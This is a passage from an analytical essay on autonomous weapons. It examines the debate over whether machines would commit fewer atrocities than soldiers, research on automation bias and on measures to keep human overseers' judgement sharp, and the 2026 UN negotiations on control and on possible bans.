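Renic and Schwarz accept that rage, fear or hatred drives much atrocity. They are more worried about cold atrocity, in which people kill by calculation and category and may feel little about their victims. They quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who thought cold violence should disturb us far more than "the beast of rage in man". They think autonomous weapons might end the misconduct of angry individuals but worsen the misconduct of systems.

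In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for Article 36, Dawes (2022) similarly argues that atrocities usually come from systems rather than cruel personalities. Research after the Holocaust found that most perpetrators were ordinary people. If orders, training and propaganda made them killers, replacing them with machines leaves the cause in place, because the same organisation programs the machines. Dawes adds that tolerance for killing can grow in steps. A force might first use autonomous weapons only against tanks, then against trucks, and later against men who travel in trucks.

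The distinction between hot and cold atrocity is a good answer to Arkin, but real massacres often mix the two. At My Lai, many of the soldiers wanted revenge, and their commanders wanted a high body count. Using a machine instead of soldiers might have removed the motive of revenge, but a machine given "anyone in this village" as its target description would still have produced the body count the commanders wanted.

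Human restraint also failed in the historical cases, since people staffed the Nazi camps and the colonial armies that Renic and Schwarz describe. The best reply is that human reluctance still made killing harder. Mass shootings distressed many of the German gunmen, and the SS adopted gas partly to spare them. This reluctance saved few lives because the regime found a method that required fewer people to face their victims. An autonomous weapon could give a government such a method from the start.

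### The 2025 exchange

Heller's article drew two replies, which appear with his answer in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic agree that people behave badly in war, but accuse Heller of comparing them with an idealised machine. One of his figures, an accuracy of nearly 95% in detecting weapons, came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls. Even if the figure is correct, such a scanner could raise about five false alarms for every real one on a street where one person in 100 carries a gun. Similarly, friendly aircraft could account for most of what the Patriot identifies as missiles.

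Schwarz and Renic want to judge systems by what they do in practice. They cite a report that people working with Maven, the American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The report is a fair warning about how armed forces will use automation. But a person approved each of those targets, so the example also supports Heller's doubts about human control.

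The legal scholar Marta Bo gives the other reply in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She objects that nobody can compare machine errors with human ones without good statistics on human targeting errors. People and machines also increasingly make mistakes together. If an engineer mislabels training images, the software then proposes a farmer as a target, and a tired officer approves the strike, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine was at fault.

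In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that his argument is a prediction that could prove false. He holds that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects that some weapons may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that passing it in dense cities may take decades or never happen. He says he will join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they never do better than soldiers.

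This position is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. It also strengthens Bo's objection, because a state cannot show that its weapon matches soldiers without knowing how often soldiers err. Heller replies that laboratory studies and marksmanship records give some indication. They do, but firing-range scores are weak evidence of how often an infantry company mistakes farmers for fighters.

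On mixed teams, Heller concludes that we want people in the loop if we cannot trust the weapon, and out of it if we can. That seems too simple, because a weapon may be more accurate than any person and still make mistakes that a person would notice. If the weapon makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 attacks, a reviewer who would make 50 working alone could catch some of the 10, provided the two tend to go wrong in different cases. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how many good decisions the reviewer would also overturn.

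### How often soldiers refuse

Hugh Thompson is the usual example of what a machine could not do. He rescued villagers at My Lai, and his radio reports of the killing seem to have helped stop it, though hundreds of people were already dead. Thompson had advantages that most of the soldiers on the ground lacked, including an armed crew who supported him and a separate chain of command.

Refusing to take part in a massacre is more common than intervening to stop one, but refusal may save nobody. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse his older men from shooting the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, and perhaps 10% to 20% of those assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. The others killed about 1,500 people that day.

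Refusing to attack protects people when the person refusing controls whether the attack happens. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, which many of the villagers had not heard about. At Kafr Qasim, police killed nearly 50 people who were coming home from work. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order, but most let people go home.

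Heller thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, and notes that more than 1,000 civilians a year were being killed deliberately in each of 20 places. But counting massacres can't establish how often soldiers refuse, and nobody has a reliable rate. A successful refusal may leave no deaths to count and no report, and a soldier who deliberately aims high is unlikely to mention it. The cases suggest that refusal is too rare to be the main protection for civilians, but that more people would be killed without it.

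Autonomy could make human restraint even rarer, because a commander would need fewer willing people. If one soldier in five refuses to join a massacre, the other four may still carry it out, but a commander who needs a hundred men has to worry about witnesses and resistance. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may need only one handler. If one handler in five would refuse, and each decides independently, a commander who can ask two has a 96% chance of finding at least one who is willing.

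Heller replies that programmers could make a weapon unable to attack anyone it recognises as a civilian, and that this would be more reliable than a soldier's conscience. It would protect civilians from a vengeful soldier or a rogue operator, but less so from a government that wants a massacre, because, as Dawes points out, people can reprogram the weapon.

### What the two sides disagree about

Heller and his critics all want less suffering in war, accept that soldiers often fail, and doubt that a supervisor with a few seconds to veto an attack is much of a safeguard. They disagree partly about the future. Heller expects machines to improve faster than soldiers, while his critics think war is too messy for that improvement to help much. Field trials could eventually settle this for particular weapons and places.

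Trials would not settle which standard to use. Heller measures success by compliance with humanitarian law, which he thinks mostly depends on visible facts, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands. His critics also value restraint that the law does not require. Heller describes British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 who scared off an unsuspecting German instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the trenches were. Heller takes this as evidence that mercy can lead to more deaths later.

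The girl with the goats in Paul Scharre's story is a harder case for Heller. Scharre believed the law allowed his team to shoot her, so a weapon that complied with the law might have shot her. Programmers could give a weapon stricter rules than the law does, such as a ban on attacking children, but someone would have to anticipate a case like hers. Critics who think it violates human dignity for a machine to kill anyone would still reject the weapon.

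People also disagree about whether to judge the weapon itself or the wars that governments fight with it. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection is that autonomous weapons would make democracies more willing to go to war, because fewer of their soldiers would die and fewer foreign civilians might too. If the weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 30% but led to 50% more wars of the same size, total civilian deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). But Heller notes that the same objection applies to high-altitude bombing and most other modern weapons.

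Heller's view still depends on sound human judgement. He wants to replace "meaningful human control" during an attack with "meaningful human certification" beforehand, an idea he takes from the engineer Mary Cummings. People would choose a lawful class of targets and confirm that the weapon can handle the mission, with time to think and without being under fire. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argues that autonomous weapons cannot yet handle attacks with high uncertainty, such as those on moving and unidentified targets.

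Certification moves the decision to a calmer moment, which should reduce errors caused by fear and exhaustion. But the people making that decision would include the handler who reloads last night's settings and the commander who has approved the same mission forty times. If routine has weakened their judgement, calmer conditions and more time will not necessarily restore it.

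## Measures to keep overseers capable

Calmer conditions may not restore a handler's judgement once it has weakened, so armed forces have good reason to prevent the decline. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on pilots, radiologists, baggage screeners and online volunteers, but hardly ever on people who oversee weapons. Their results suggest which measures deserve a military trial and roughly what drawbacks each would have.

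### Answering before the machine

People should find it harder to defer to a machine without thinking if they must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These participants followed significantly fewer wrong suggestions. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

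A later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), was less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down.

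Answering first also did little to help Holbrook's participants, who mostly changed their answers when the robot disagreed. They had only glimpsed each image, so they had little basis for rejecting the robot's opinion. The measure probably works only if overseers have a good view of the target and time to study it. A handler could use a version of it by drawing the search area on a map before the software proposes one.

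### Seeing the machine fail

The Patriot crews of 2003 had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested the effect of showing trainees automation failures, using 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not as thoroughly as they should have. Such training requires little beyond simulator time, and an armed force could repeat it after each software update.

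Designers can also display the machine's confidence. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid for handling ice on the wings. Instructors who saw the aid's confidence rise and fall stalled the aircraft less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Such displays have not reliably helped elsewhere. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (a standardised effect of −0.23). Showing the AI's confidence or its explanations made no significant difference.

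A confidence score can also measure something other than what the operator needs to know. A score of 91% might mean that the man on the screen is very probably a militia member, but the operator would not know whether the child beside him will still be there in a minute.

### Planted errors and slower shifts

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screeners whether they found them. An armed force could plant deliberately wrong strike proposals among the real ones, provided the system blocked any planted strike that an operator approved.

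Laboratory work gives some support to planting errors for overseers to catch. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but after a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, people kept reporting targets at a sensible rate even when targets became rare again. This suggests that a concentrated session of planted errors at the start of a shift might do more good than a few scattered through it.

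Errors planted among the proposals also measure what share of errors operators catch on the job. Suppose examiners add 24 wrong proposals to a shift of 480, which take 24 minutes to review at a minute each. If the operator catches about 70%, chance alone could move the score for one shift by 18 percentage points either way, but over 20 shifts the margin shrinks to about four. However, examiners can plant only the errors they have thought of. They can easily label a tractor as a tank, but a proposal that is accurate and lawful yet still shouldn't go ahead is much harder to fake, and the examiners might not agree on the right answer.

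Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of working baggage screeners' results on planted threats and found that detection got worse on longer shifts when bags were coming through quickly. The decline appeared within the first ten minutes of these busy shifts. European rules say screeners should not normally look at images for more than 20 minutes without a break.

Time on task may matter less than pace. Daniela Buser and colleagues (2020) had professional screeners complete an hour of simulated screening and found no clear drop in detection. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial covering about 1.2 million women in England's breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each mammogram. In half the batches, the second reader worked in a different order so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same mammogram. The readers found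 cancer in 0.88% of women with the changed order and 0.87% with the usual one.

On this evidence, a limit on proposals per hour looks more promising than frequent rotation, but a headquarters would have to add operators or strike fewer targets. Reviewing 480 proposals takes 8 hours at one minute each and 40 hours at five minutes each, so keeping the same pace would require five operators instead of one. A commander under pressure will be tempted to lift the limit when operators most need it.

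### Pauses and photographs

Nobody seems to have tested John Emery's "meaningful inefficiencies" (deliberate delays for moral reasoning) on targeting staff. In the best-known experiment on hurry and conscience, from 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those just on time and 10% of those who were late. Some students were due to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

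The groups were small, but the result suggests that a pause helps by removing the hurry, and that a moral text on the screen would add little. In a larger study that pooled results from 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) similarly found that recalling the Ten Commandments did not make people cheat less on a puzzle task.

Pauses take up a much smaller share of a handler's time than of an operator's. An operator who thought for two minutes about each of 480 proposals would need 16 hours, twice the length of the shift. A handler who spends ten minutes on moral questions before a six-hour mission delays it by less than 3% of its length. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to act can't pause at all, so someone has to consider any moral questions earlier, when deciding whether to switch on automatic mode.

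One obvious measure against dehumanisation is to show overseers the people affected. Yehonatan Turner reported an experiment like this to a radiologists' conference in 2008. Radiologists read scans that came with a photograph of the patient. Three months later they read 81 of the same scans without the photograph, unaware that they had seen them before, and did not report about 80% of the incidental findings they had reported the first time. This figure overstates the photograph's effect, because Turner had picked scans on which the radiologists had already found something, and they would have missed some of those findings on a second reading anyway. The result also may not apply to weapons operators, since a radiologist wants to help the patient in the photograph, while an operator may have orders to kill the person he sees.

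### Practice without the machine

Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined studies of how skills fade and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones. American aviation regulators, worried about the same problem, urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

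The equivalent for weapons would be to have handlers choose targets themselves on recorded video, explain their choices to someone with experience, and then learn what was really there. One day a month would take about a twentieth of their working time. This practice should help handlers recognise what they see, such as men in rows who are praying, but no trial has measured whether it preserves moral judgement. It would also be the only one of these measures to help recruits who have never chosen a target, since the others assume that handlers already have some skill to protect.

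### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments could agree to require such measures. The report that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 deals with human control mainly in paragraph 36. The group's chair presented the report a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that autonomous weapons are used lawfully, measures for exercising both, and steps to reduce risk over a weapon's life. He said these all rest on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

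Paragraph 36 of the draft, as it stood on 1 September, set out four measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. States would restrict its targets, running time, area of operation and number of attacks. Only a human could change its targets and mission parameters, and someone would be able to deactivate it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that another paragraph in the July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

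Delegates then reworked the text during the last week. A United Nations transcript records one delegation saying that it preferred the original paragraph 36 but would accept a revision. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The Spanish journalist Morales (2026) concluded in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what delegates discussed than of what every state accepted.

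Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Turkey's delegate used the phrase "control and human judgment" shortly before the adoption, and the chair used it shortly after. If the final wording matches that phrase, a state could argue that the judgement must be human but that software may supply the control.

Turkey does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It also stated for the record that these terms create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair had already asked delegations in 2025 whether people could sometimes exercise control before an attack instead of during it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Under Turkey's reading, a handler would exercise judgement mainly at launch, and nobody would have a duty to watch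 what follows.

### Presence, opportunity and capacity

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) has the fullest list of measures concerning overseers. They are grouped below by what each would give an overseer.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it gives the overseer |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations | Presence |
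| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Opportunity |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Opportunity |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct mechanism | Opportunity, if a person controls it |
| Understandable interfaces | Opportunity |
| Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | Capacity |
| Measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias | Capacity |

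Most items on the list concern opportunity, as do most earlier proposals for control. Predictability, which the July draft required, also concerns opportunity because it lets a handler judge a mission in advance.

The draft's two measures for capacity are limited. States "should" mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft names no method. The training covers instructions and what the weapon can do. It could make a recruit competent initially, but the draft includes no check that the same person is still competent three years later. The draft includes "due regard for ethical considerations" but no protection for a handler who refuses to launch on ethical grounds. It almost entirely omits willingness to refuse, the part of capacity that Kelman's theory most concerns.

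A British parliamentary committee reached a similar view about civilian software in September 2026, writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in time.

### Green's critique

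Ben Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they share two flaws. The first is that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. The second is that the policies make faulty or controversial software look acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a decision others made when they bought the system.

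Green proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Green's evidence comes from settings such as courts and welfare offices, and an army will not publish its targeting software for comment. But his demand for evidence applies well to weapons. The December draft tells states to test the weapon in realistic simulations. A rule like Green's would also require them to test how many flawed missions the handlers stop. If the handlers stopped hardly any, the state could not count their presence as a safeguard when it asked to field the weapon.

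This rule would be demanding, perhaps too demanding, because artillery officers don't have to provide the same proof. Green would presumably answer that nobody defends artillery by saying that an overseer will catch its mistakes.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference was supposed to decide what to do with the September text. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology and raised procedural objections, which Reuters says forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Israel also opposed binding rules.

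Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

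The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a binding text again in 2028. Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare a separate process, like those that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those bans. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons, though it might still affect what their allies and suppliers are willing to do.

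### Banning weapons that target people

Some organisations think rules on oversight will never be enough where the targets are people. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that fire because of "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. Human Rights Watch also wants the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, though it was willing to leave this to later negotiations so the September text could pass.

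In its working paper, the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because the person it detects may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also sees a risk that armed groups or criminals could acquire these weapons, and that police would use them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

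The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target by carrying troops stops being one when they get off, which may be an hour before the weapon finds it. The December draft restricted the weapons to military objects, but that restriction was gone by July.

These arguments hold even if handlers never lose any judgement. A conscientious handler still can't know at launch whether a man will surrender four hours later. None of the measures above fixes that, because they improve the handler but don't change when the handler has to decide. The ban would also prevent the cases in which a handler's indifference does the most damage, such as a gun set to shoot anyone who crosses a border strip.

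Russia replies that existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate also argued that the weapons could reduce harm. Heller's argument partly supports this, because a ban on every weapon that targets people would also rule out one that had proved better than soldiers at recognising a surrender.

Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. But it leaves each state to decide how much judgement a handler must be able to exercise before launching, and for how long one launch may count as a decision. A state that decides badly may not find out until people have been killed. On the other hand, a general ban gives up whatever good the best future weapons might do, and its supporters have to hold that this is worth it. That view seems easier to defend for a crowded town than for a trench line that civilians left years ago.

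The ban would also miss some of the overseers whose work best fits Kelman's theory. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name used decision-support software, and people carried out the strikes. A drone that hunts one named man would probably also fall outside the ban if states kept the September exception for specific targets. Protecting people from strikes approved by tired or indifferent overseers would require separate rules for targeting software.
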